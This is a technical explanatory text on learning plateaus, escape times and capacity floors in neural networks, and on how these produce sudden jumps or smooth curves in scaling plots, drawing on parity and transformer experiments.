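A language model has to learn many things in the same training run, but a task with a single parity doesn't capture this. Alongside their work on Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on what they call a linear map, which requires learning 16 sparse parities in the same run. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of a different set of three input bits, and these sets stay the same throughout the run.

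When a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads learned the output bits, its total loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops. Baherwani and colleagues found that the model learned one output bit at a drop. During one drop they examined closely, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly over the input switched at the same time to the three relevant bits. Models with different starting weights learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

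Finding the relevant bits was the hard part. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias that directed attention to the correct bits, the plateau disappeared. With 8 relevant bits per output instead of 3, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bias learned the task in under 1,000. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, so the extra difficulty is roughly as expected.

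Models with more heads consistently reached a lower loss in the fixed number of steps. Adding heads normally makes a model larger, so Baherwani and colleagues also varied the number of heads while keeping the total width at 128. Even a model with 128 heads of size 1 learned the map quickly. The parameter count barely changes in this comparison, so the benefit came at least partly from the number of separate attention patterns. The researchers suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so more heads give a better chance of finding the right one. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't test it by tracking what individual heads attended to before finding the right pattern. Final loss also can't show whether a model with few heads would eventually have learned the remaining parities.

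Extra depth had the opposite effect. One-layer models reliably solved the task, while models of the same width with 8 or 12 layers failed to do so within 10,000 steps. The deeper models have many more parameters, so a scaling plot would show the ability disappearing with size. Baherwani and colleagues think that passing information through several attention layers makes a single sparse pattern harder to learn.

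This result is specific to the task, as their second set of experiments shows. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that changes in steps, and three neighbouring cells in the previous row determine each new cell. In the harder version, each example follows one of many possible rules, and the model must infer the rule from the earlier rows before applying it. One layer was not enough for this, and each increase in depth lowered the final loss and sped up learning. Extra layers did not help when all examples followed the same rule.

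More heads helped here too, as long as each was large enough. At a fixed total width, 128 heads of size 1 learned much more slowly than fewer, larger heads, probably because each head must be large enough to carry information about the rule. With rows of 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, although the rules were no more complicated than with shorter rows. Directing attention to the three relevant cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps.

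### Why width helps more in some experiments than in others

These findings fit together once the number of neurons is separated from the number of usefully different neurons. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, define effective width, $R$, as roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate what all the neurons compute. A thousand near-copies of one neuron have an effective width close to 1. Using a simplified model of training, they estimate how many fresh examples, $N$, a network needs before the hidden positions have a detectable effect on its gradients. Up to constants and logarithms,

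$$N R \approx n^{k-1}.$$

A known parity takes only about $k$ neurons to represent, but finding an unknown one requires either many different neurons or a lot of data. With fresh examples, $N$ grows throughout training, so even a narrow network eventually finds the parity. With a fixed dataset, $N$ can't usefully exceed $m$, which suggests a minimum effective width of about $n^{k-1}/m$, so doubling the data would halve the width needed. This is only a rough guide because the formula assumes fresh samples, but it matches the general trend in Edelman and colleagues' grid.

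It also suggests why millions of neurons helped so little in Barak and colleagues' experiments. The formula allows a wide network to learn faster only if its neurons are different enough. Singh and colleagues prove that this speedup is possible with neurons designed to cover different groups of inputs. Neurons that start with small random weights on all the inputs are probably much more alike, at least in how strongly they respond to the hidden positions. Starting each neuron with only a few connections makes the best ones stand out, and a wider network is then more likely to contain one.

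On the linear map, the transformer has to find 16 separate patterns before training ends. If more heads increase the chance of finding each pattern in time, the final loss falls as heads are added, even if there is a minimum time to learn any one parity. Extra layers don't necessarily provide more independent attempts at the same pattern, so width can help while depth hurts.

Direct evidence for the formula comes only from very small problems. Singh and colleagues tested parities of three positions among 5 to 11 inputs, which allow at most 2,048 possible examples. The effective width, summed over the training steps until a run succeeded, grew roughly as $n^2$, as predicted. With 10 inputs, networks with a larger effective width fitted their training examples in fewer steps. Their test performance also improved sooner, but only up to a point, beyond which greater effective width delayed it.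 Singh and colleagues suspect that, beyond this point, the output layer fits the training examples so quickly that little error remains to push the first layer towards the hidden positions.

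## When does a plateau in training become a jump across model size or compute?

A network large enough to learn a parity still scores 50 per cent if training stops during the plateau, so whether a plateau shows up on a scaling plot depends on how long each model trained.

Let $t^*(N)$ be the escape time, the amount of training after which a model with $N$ parameters leaves the plateau on some task. If $T(N)$ is the training length and $N_{\min}$ the capacity floor, the finished model has the ability if

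$$N \geq N_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad T(N) \geq t^*(N).$$

A cross-scale jump appears where one model on the plot fails one of these conditions and the next larger model meets both. This rule is simplified because it treats an ability as something a model either has or lacks and assigns each model size a single escape time, although escape times also vary between seeds.

$T$ and $t^*$ must be in the same unit, and the choice of unit can matter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists eight model sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. But the batch size grew from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model to 3.2 million for the largest, so the smallest took about 600,000 steps and the largest about 94,000. $T$ is therefore constant across the family if measured in tokens, but falls by a factor of about six as the models grow if measured in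 steps. Tokens are the natural unit if a plateau lasts until the network has seen enough examples to detect a weak signal, as in sparse parity with small batches. If it lasts because each step can move the weights only a limited distance, steps are the better unit, and by that measure the largest GPT-3 model had the least training.

### Where a cross-scale jump can come from

If every model has the same escape time and the same training length, performance does not jump across scale, however abrupt the individual training curves are. For example, if every model leaves the plateau at 200 billion tokens, models of every size fail after 100 billion tokens and succeed after 300 billion, so the scaling plot is flat at either training length.

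If larger models leave the plateau sooner, an ability can jump with model size when all models are trained for the same number of steps $T$. The jump occurs at the size $N$ where the time needed to leave the plateau, $t^*(N)$, falls to $T$. Smaller models would gain the same ability with more training, but their training ends before they leave the plateau.

A capacity floor also produces a jump at a fixed training length, but more training would not help the models below it. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with $l$ sequential reasoning steps might need a number of layers proportional to $l$, and that answering factual questions without looking anything up might need enough parameters to store the facts.

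If tokens are the right unit, one or both of these explanations must account for the GPT-3 models' jump in three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters. More training tokens can't explain it, because the smaller models were trained on just as many.

Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a more informative case. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM scored at chance with 62 billion parameters and clearly above it with 540 billion. Both models were trained on about 780 billion tokens, which I calculated by dividing the compute listed for each by $6N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Chinchilla, which is close in size to the smaller PaLM at 70 billion parameters, was still at chance when given one worked example, despite training on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as the larger PaLM. If the training data were comparable,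 either the number of tokens needed to leave the plateau fell by a factor of at least 1.8 between 70 and 540 billion parameters, or the minimum model size for learning the task lies somewhere in that range. The two developers used different data, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The remaining possibility is that the escape time is about the same at every size and larger models train for longer. Extra width did little to shorten the plateau on parity with fresh data, and the same is true of some other tasks. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose neurons square their summed inputs. The network learns to imitate a smaller network of the same kind, seeing each example only once. During the plateau, each neuron's overlap with the target grows exponentially and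 independently of the other neurons. The plateau ends when the neuron with the largest initial overlap has aligned with the target, so extra neurons shorten it only by making a large initial overlap more likely.

A rough estimate suggests that this benefit is modest. With 10,000 inputs, a random neuron's overlap with a given target neuron is typically about 0.007, and the largest overlap among 100 such neurons is about 0.027. If all neurons grow at the same exponential rate, the time to reach a fixed overlap depends on the logarithm of the starting value, so having 100 neurons instead of one shortens that time by a little over a quarter. Bocchi and colleagues likewise conclude that extra width speeds up escape only modestly.

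### A floor that depends on the other tasks

As shown earlier, three ReLU neurons can compute a parity of three inputs, but the floor for the same parity can be much higher if the network has other things to learn. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks on five parities at once. Part of the input indicated which parity to compute, and some parities came up much more often than others. With ample data and training, the results fitted a simple model in which each parity takes about four hidden units and the network uses its units for the most common parities first. The floor is then about 4 units for the most common parity and about 20 for the fifth most common, although both are equally hard to represent.

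The fit was noisy, and in repeated runs some networks used their few units to learn a rare parity and failed to learn a common one. Still, the result suggests that the size of the smallest network that could represent a task is the wrong way to estimate how large a language model must be to learn it, since a language model learns thousands of things at once.

Nam and colleagues also work out whether training time or model size limits learning in their simplified model. Rarer skills take longer to learn, so a large model with little training stops before it has learned all the skills it has room for, while a small model with a lot of training is limited by its capacity. When a compute budget is split most efficiently between the two, training lasts just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model has room for. The capacity floor and the escape time therefore produce a threshold at about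 the same model size. This makes it particularly hard to tell from a series of compute-optimal models which of the two is responsible for a jump, at least if language models behave like this one.

### An example with 20 tokens per parameter

Suppose a task has an escape time of 10 billion tokens at every model size and no relevant capacity floor. A developer trains four models, each on 20 tokens per parameter.

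| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, operations | Has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | no |
| 300 million | 6 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ | no |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | yes |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | yes |

The ability appears between 300 million and 1 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the threshold is 500 million parameters, because a model of that size trains on 10 billion tokens. The ability depends on the number of training tokens rather than model size, so the 100-million-parameter model would also gain it if it trained on 10 billion tokens instead of 2 billion.

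The apparent compute threshold is just as misleading. Training the smallest model on 10 billion tokens takes $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, less than the 300-million-parameter model used and a twentieth of what the 1-billion-parameter model used. On a plot against compute, a model that succeeds would appear to the left of one that fails.

If the developer trained all four models on 300 billion tokens, they would all succeed and the threshold would vanish.

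Suppose instead that the task has a capacity floor at 500 million parameters, and that models above the floor escape the plateau after 10 billion tokens. The results in the table would be the same, but the two smaller models would still fail after 300 billion tokens. The first plot is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't enough to conclude that small models can't learn the task.

The threshold also depends on choices that hardly affect average loss. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a report on a family of open language models, describes tests of different ratios of tokens to parameters at 111, 256 and 590 million parameters. Relative to the loss expected for the same compute, loss was about equally good anywhere between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. On the invented task, a model with 256 million parameters would fail at 20 tokens per parameter (5.1 billion tokens) and succeed at 40 (10.2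 billion). Two developers could therefore follow equally sensible recipes and report size thresholds that differ by a factor of two.

### How long models train now

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Most developers now use well over 20 tokens per parameter.

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked the documentation of 257 base models, which are language models before any further training to make them useful as assistants. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters. It was 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI development,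 puts the growth in this ratio at 3.1 times a year since 2022 for models with public weights. (It counts only the parameters that a model uses on each token.)

At 6,800 tokens per parameter, the 100-million-parameter model in the example would train on 680 billion tokens, 68 times the escape time. A plateau that ends after 10 billion tokens would no longer cause a cross-scale jump among typical current models. Only tasks with escape times in the hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens could still produce one. Older scaling plots, especially those of small models trained with the 2022 recipe, are much more likely to show jumps caused by plateaus.

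The medians also show that training length now grows slowly with model size. If we roughly assume that typical models in each size band are ten times larger than those in the band below, total training tokens rise by a factor of about 1.5 from the smallest band to the middle one and about 2 from the middle band to the largest. Under the 2022 recipe, they would rise by a factor of ten each time.

Training length often doesn't grow with model size within a family. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 2 trillion tokens for both the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. It lists about 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B, which also works out to about 15 trillion tokens. A jump between model sizes in such a family is hard to explain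 by longer training, at least when training length is measured in tokens.

### How sharpness carries over from training to scale

A sudden jump during training doesn't have to produce an equally sudden jump across sizes. Suppose that the escape time falls as a power of model size and the training length grows as another power:

$$t^*(N) = cN^{-a}, \qquad T(N) = kN^{b}.$$

If $a$ is 0, size has no effect on the escape time. If $b$ is 0, all models train for the same length, and if $b$ is 1, they all train on the same number of tokens per parameter.

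Suppose also that accuracy depends only on how far training has gone relative to the escape time, $T/t^*$. In other words, models of different sizes have the same training curve, stretched or compressed in time. For the finished models,

$$\frac{T(N)}{t^*(N)} = \frac{k}{c}\,N^{a+b}.$$

Let $w$ be the factor by which training must increase to take a model from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual gain. Moving between the same two points on the scaling plot requires $T/t^*$ to grow by $w$, so size must grow by

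$$w^{1/(a+b)}.$$

Training compute is about $6NT$, which grows as $N^{1+b}$, so it must grow by

$$w^{(1+b)/(a+b)}.$$

Nam and colleagues' simplified model gives a rough idea of $w$. In that model, a skill's strength follows an S-shaped logistic curve during training. If the skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, reaching 90 per cent takes 1.9 times as much training as reaching 10 per cent. If it starts at about one part in 59,000, the factor is 1.5. A lower start makes the plateau longer and the jump sharper relative to it. Rarer skills follow the same curve more slowly, so their $w$ is the same. Actual networks took longer than the model predicts to finish learning a skill, so their $w$ would be somewhat larger.

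The table shows how a jump with $w = 1.5$ would look in different series of models.

| $a$ | $b$ | Factor in size | Factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 0.345 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

In the top row, the escape time falls slowly with size and all models train on the same number of tokens. A jump that takes 50 per cent more training in a single run then takes a nearly tenfold increase in size. With a constant escape time and a fixed number of tokens per parameter ($a = 0$, $b = 1$), the same jump takes only 50 per cent more parameters. The rise is steeper in this second case even though size has no effect on how quickly a model learns, so a steep rise in a scaling plot is not evidence that size itself matters.

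The value 0.3 for $b$ is close to the upper end of what Huang and colleagues' medians imply. The value 0.345 comes from Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation, which preceded the 2022 recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues summarise it as making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens when compute increases tenfold. For the same task, with the same escape time at each size, the transition would therefore be twice as wide in model size under the older advice as under the newer.

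A transition in size is sharper than the one in training only if $a+b$ is greater than 1. In compute, it is sharper only if $a$ is greater than 1, so that doubling a model's size more than halves its escape time. The estimate for quadratic networks is far below 1. Having a hundred times as many neurons cuts the escape time by a little over a quarter, which corresponds to an $a$ of about 0.07. At a fixed training length, that would spread the transition over a three-hundredfold range of sizes.

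If $a+b$ is zero, size has no effect on the final score. If it is negative, larger models are further from escaping the plateau when training ends. The ability can then disappear as models grow, as it did in the deeper transformers that Baherwani and colleagues trained on the linear map.

The formulas don't account for a capacity floor, a minimum size below which a model can't learn the task. If every model above the floor trains well past its escape time, the transition across model size can be as sharp as the floor itself, whatever the value of $w$.

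### Gaps between models

Wide gaps in size between models can also make a gradual change look like a jump. The two largest GPT-3 models have 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold gap. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, describes six models trained on 300 billion tokens each. The largest has 280 billion parameters and the second largest has 7.1 billion, a 39-fold gap.

A transition that spans a 7.6-fold increase in model size would fit entirely inside either gap. The smaller model would be near the bottom of the curve and the larger near the top, so the line between them would look the same as if the transition spanned a 1.5-fold increase. If the developer had trained a model at every doubling of size, about three would have fallen within the 7.6-fold transition, and the plot would have shown a slope.

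On RACE-h, a reading test from high-school exams with four options per question, the Gopher models' accuracy was 26.0 per cent at 1.4 billion parameters, 30.6 at 7.1 billion and 71.6 at 280 billion. The last increase may look sudden because it spans more than five doublings of model size. The published scores are consistent with either a steady gain of less than 8 points per doubling over that range or a sudden jump at, say, 100 billion parameters.

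The same paper gives scores of 46.8 per cent for GPT-3 and 47.9 per cent for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and is larger than Gopher. Both models trained on about as many tokens as Gopher but scored far lower, so neither size nor the number of tokens can explain the difference. *Scaling Language Models* concludes that both scale and data were crucial to Gopher's result.

### Context, data and repetition

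Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) show in *The emergence of sparse attention* how features of the data can determine the length of a plateau. They study tasks in which a transformer must learn to attend to a few relevant tokens among many. In their simplest task, the input is a sequence of $\ell$ random tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last token only. The model has to learn which token to attend to and what function to apply to it.

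Each of these is hard to learn without the other. At the start, attention is spread evenly, so the relevant token makes up only $1/\ell$ of the attention output, and the weights that compute the function get a very weak signal. The attention gets no signal, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the weights do something useful with it, so the weights learn first. As they improve, attending more to the relevant token begins to reduce the error. The added attention strengthens the signal for the weights, and as the weights improve further, the signal for the attention also gets stronger.

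Let $u$ measure how far the weights have moved towards the correct function, and let $s$ be the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others. Both start at zero. While the relevant token still has a small share of the attention, that share is about $e^s/\ell$, and Zucchet and colleagues' equations reduce to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{e^{s}}{\sqrt{d}\,\ell}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{u\,e^{s}}{\sqrt{d}\,\ell}.$$

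Dividing one by the other gives $ds/du = u$, so $s = u^2/2$. Substituting this into the equation for $u$ and integrating gives an escape time of

$$\sqrt{d}\,\ell\int_0^\infty e^{-u^2/2}\,du \approx 1.25\,\sqrt{d}\,\ell.$$

Halfway through the plateau, the relevant token's share of the attention has grown by only a quarter. It has doubled by three-quarters of the way through, and reaches ten times its starting value at 97 per cent. With 256 tokens, that is still only about 4 per cent of the attention.

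Zucchet and colleagues use a cruder approximation around the starting point, which adds a logarithmic factor to the escape time. Their simulations fit a pure power law almost perfectly. It includes $B$, the number of times that the relevant token appears in the sequence:

$$t_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\,\ell^{0.99}\,B^{-0.99}\,d^{0.49}.$$

Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau last twice as long, and so does quadrupling the dimension of the data. Putting the relevant token in the sequence twice halves the plateau's duration, because the model then starts with twice as much total attention on that token.

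Repetition across examples also shortens the plateau, but through a different mechanism. If the relevant token is one particular fixed vector with probability $p$ and random otherwise, the model learns early what to do with that vector. This draws attention to the right position, which speeds up learning for all other vectors. The plateau shortens by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2d + (1-p)^2}$. With 256 dimensions, repeating a vector in a tenth of the examples cuts the plateau to a little over half its length. However, a model trained on varied data eventually does better.

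Real transformers follow the same trends with different exponents. For a transformer with two layers and four attention heads, trained with the Adam optimiser, the fitted law is

$$t_{\text{plateau}} = 0.76\,d^{1.29}\,\ell^{0.80}\,B^{-0.80}.$$

On the hardest versions of the task, training left the plateau almost a hundred times sooner with the Adam optimiser than with plain stochastic gradient descent.

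Zucchet and colleagues also tested a task closer to what language models do. The model reads a list of pairs, then one item from the list, and has to name its partner. Here the number of training steps to reach 5 per cent accuracy was

$$t_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the list. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau nearly five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together. Repetition within a list shortened the plateau by up to a factor of four, and repetition across examples by up to a factor of two. Too much of either led the model to shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent item, that failed on lists without repetition.

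Model size had much less influence. When Zucchet and colleagues varied it on the linear task, the plateau's length scaled as the number of layers to the power 0.06 and the number of heads to the power 0.16, so doubling the heads lengthened it by about 12 per cent. They did not adjust the learning rate for each size, which may account for the slight slowdown. Taken at face value, these results put $a$ just below zero for this task. A scaling plot would then show no advantage for larger models if all models trained for the same number of steps, but it would show a sharp jump, caused entirely by longer training, if steps grew in proportion to size.

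A change in the data can also move a threshold a long way. If the change multiplies the escape time by $f$ at every size, it multiplies the threshold size by $f^{1/(a+b)}$. Doubling the context length of the small transformer multiplies its escape time by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74. If escape time doesn't depend on size and the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, the threshold size would also grow by a factor of 1.74. With $a = 0.2$ and the same training length for every model, it would grow by a factor of 16. When $a+b$ is small, offsetting a moderately harder dataset takes a much larger model, and two families' thresholds can differ greatly for reasons unrelated to their architecture.

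Other experiments also support the idea that the training data determine how long the plateau lasts, though the details depend on the task. Baherwani and colleagues found that context length was the main influence in their cellular automata, but a longer context didn't always lengthen the plateau. With only two rows of 64 cells, the model saw too few transitions to work out the rule, and adding rows at first shortened the plateau. In the task described in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), each group has several candidate answers, and an extra cue indicates the right one. The model quickly learns to assign equal probability to each candidate, and then its loss stays flat until it learns to use the cue. The number of candidates determined the loss during the plateau but didn't affect the plateau's length, which depended on the number of examples to learn.

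### Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Zucchet and colleagues point out that most plots of emergence in large models use compute on the horizontal axis. Compute combines model size and training length, so readers can't tell from these plots whether longer training, greater capacity or both produced the jump. Two more measurements on the four invented models would make this much easier to tell. One is to train the 300-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, and the other is to test the 1-billion-parameter model at a checkpoint after 6 billion tokens, where the smaller model originally stopped. All four explanations below are consistent with the original plot.

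| Explanation | 300 million parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Escape time of 10 billion tokens at every size | succeeds | fails |
| Escape time of 17 billion tokens at 300 million parameters, 5 billion at 1 billion | succeeds | succeeds |
| Floor at 500 million parameters, escape time of 5 billion tokens above it | fails | succeeds |
| Floor at 500 million parameters, escape time of 10 billion tokens above it | fails | fails |

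The checkpoint test takes almost no extra compute if the developer saved checkpoints. It compares two model sizes after the same amount of training, so training length can't explain a difference between them. The batch size should also match, or the two models will have had different numbers of updates. Because of the learning-rate schedule, an early checkpoint is at a slight disadvantage to a finished model, so the larger model's success at 6 billion tokens is stronger evidence than its failure would be.

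Extended training takes more compute, and its results are lopsided in a different way. If the small model succeeds, it is above the capacity floor and the question is settled. If it fails, its escape time is longer than 300 billion tokens. The model might escape at 400 billion or never, so no finite run can prove that there is a floor.

A researcher can get around this by making the task easier to learn without making it easier to perform. One way is to add repetition to the small model's training data, then test it on data without repetition. Another is to direct the model's attention to the relevant tokens during training, as Baherwani and colleagues did on the linear map, then remove the help and see whether the ability survives further training. If the small model can do the task unaided by the end, it has enough capacity, and it originally failed because of how it was trained. If it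 still fails, it becomes more plausible that the model is too small, but it may have needed a different kind of help.

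## How can many sudden gains add up to a smooth scaling curve?

A language model's average loss falls smoothly with more training and larger model size, even though performance on a single task can jump suddenly in either case. This can happen if a model learns thousands of separate skills, each at its own point in training and only above its own minimum model size. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) works out the resulting average loss and tests the idea on a collection of parity tasks, then on language models.

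### Separate skills with unequal frequencies

The quantization model assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a skill or not. Networks learn the most useful skills first. If we rank the skills from most to least common, the share of tokens that require skill $j$ follows a power law:

$$p_j \propto \frac{1}{j^{\alpha+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth skill comes up about 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often.

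In the simplest version, each token requires exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount. The avoidable loss that remains after $q$ skills is then proportional to the share of tokens that require a rarer one:

$$\sum_{j>q} p_j \;\propto\; q^{-\alpha} \quad \text{(approximately)}.$$

Every new skill still makes the average loss drop suddenly, but the drops soon become too small to see. Learning skill number $q$ removes about $\alpha/q$ of the remaining avoidable loss. With $\alpha = 0.4$, that is 4 per cent for the tenth skill and 0.4 per cent for the hundredth.

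Model size and training length each limit $q$. If every skill takes up $c$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for $N/c$ skills, and the avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This is the same form as the size term in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula. For training length, Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the most common skill takes $t_1$ steps, skill $j$ takes $t_1 j^{\alpha+1}$, so after $S$ steps the network has had time to learn

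$$q = \left(\frac{S}{t_1}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

skills, and the avoidable loss falls as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The table uses $\alpha = 0.4$.

| Skill | Parameters needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $c$ | $t_1$ |
| 10th | $10c$ | $25t_1$ |
| 100th | $100c$ | $631t_1$ |

Ten times the parameters make room for ten times as many skills, but ten times the training steps are enough to learn only $10^{1/1.4}$, or about 5.2, times as many. The number of skills a model learns is the smaller of the number it has room for and the number it has enough steps to learn. A model with $100c$ parameters has room for 100 skills, but in $25t_1$ steps it learns only ten. A model a tenth of the size would learn the same ten in as many steps.

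Each skill thus has one threshold in model size and another in training time, and neither can be calculated from the other without knowing $c$ and $t_1$. The escape time is the same at every size above the capacity floor. If a developer increases training steps in proportion to parameters, the number of skills that fit in the model grows as $N$, but the number it has time to learn grows only as $N^{0.71}$. Beyond some size, training length therefore limits how many skills the model learns. Longer training then produces both the smooth fall in loss from model to model and the sudden arrival of each skill.

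The amount of space a skill takes up can depend on the model's architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same framework to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more skills with the same number of parameters and training tokens.

A fixed dataset adds a third limit. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, it can't learn skills that appear fewer times than that in the dataset. The number of learnable skills then grows with dataset size in the same way as it grows with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this to models that train repeatedly on limited text, and notes that repetition doesn't create new rare skills.

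### Five hundred parities at once

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity, which fits the model's assumptions. Each of its 500 subtasks is to compute the parity of a different set of three bits from the same 100 random bits. Another 500 bits, exactly one of which is on in each example, indicate which subtask applies. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common subtask appears about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

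They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps on fresh examples. In separate runs, they trained a network with ample capacity on fixed datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The total loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, steps and dataset size. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply. These drops came at different points, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, perhaps because the starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

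The exponents matched the theory less well. The time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81, whereas the model assumes −1, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. With the measured exponent, ten times the steps would give about 7.6 times as many learned subtasks instead of 5.2. The total loss also fell faster than predicted, as a power law in steps with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. Faster learning of rare subtasks explains less than half of this gap, since it would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. Some of the rest probably comes from having only 500 subtasks, because the loss falls faster than a power law once a network has few subtasks left to learn.

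When Michaud and colleagues varied the frequencies, the exponent for parameters was also lower than its predicted value of $\alpha$ for small $\alpha$ and higher for large $\alpha$. They suspect that a network's size affects how well training works, whereas the model only accounts for its effect on how many skills fit.

### The optimiser changes the threshold in time

These experiments used the Adam optimiser, which may be why rare subtasks took less time to learn than predicted. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

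They explain it with a simpler optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. As long as the common skill has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction in which almost every parameter moves, and the rare skill makes hardly any progress. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient disappears and the rare skill's gradient sets the direction instead. With plain gradient descent, the two gradients add up, so each skill advances at a speed proportional to its frequency. Adam's behaviour falls somewhere between those of these two optimisers.

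In the extreme case, the network learns skills one after another and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to the number of steps $S$, and the loss falls as $S^{-\alpha}$. In the parity experiment with 500 subtasks, learning time grew roughly as rank to the power 1.13, which is closer to the exponent of 1 in this case than to the 1.4 assumed in the quantization model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the task with four settings of Adam, the best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions.

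If the network learns the first skill after $t_1$ steps, it learns the hundredth after $631t_1$ steps under one rule and $100t_1$ under the other, with the same capacity floor. Changing the optimiser could therefore remove a cross-scale jump that was due to short training. Because of the domino effect, the escape time for a skill can also depend on what else the network has to learn, so measuring it by training on that skill alone could be misleading.

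### From assumptions to calculated learning times

Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn skills suddenly, while Nam and colleagues derive this from a simplified model of training. Their model has a ready-made function for each parity, multiplied by two trainable weights. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, which produces the S-shaped curve described earlier. No two parities apply to the same input, so each can be solved separately. Adding the results gives the same exponents as the quantization model.

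A real network has to discover each parity for itself. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by training a network on a single parity and fitting one number per resource to it. That network took about 22 times as long as the simplified model and needed about 800 examples of the skill. With these numbers fixed, they predicted fairly well when their two-layer network would learn each of five parities. If 800 examples were also enough in a larger task, a skill that appeared once in 10,000 examples would require a dataset of 8 million.

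Real networks improved more abruptly with dataset size than the simplified model did. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common skills. But in a transformer trained on five parities, the time at which each skill emerged followed the predicted power of the skill's rank.

With $\alpha = 0.4$, their rule for splitting compute efficiently turns a tenfold increase in compute into 2.6 times as many parameters and 3.8 times as many training steps, which cuts the avoidable loss by about a third. When $\alpha$ is much smaller, steps should grow almost in proportion to parameters, as in the Chinchilla recipe.

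The simplified model rules out interference between skills from the start. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove a similar result for a network in which neurons could interfere with one another. The network learns to imitate a sum of many components, each of which depends on one direction in the input. Component $p$ has a strength proportional to $p^{-\beta}$. For every component the network learns, there is a time shortly before which the responsible neuron is still almost unaligned with it and shortly after which the two are almost perfectly aligned. At a given learning rate, this time grows roughly as $p^{\beta}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total loss after $t$ steps at width $m$ is

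$$m^{1-2\beta} + t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}.$$

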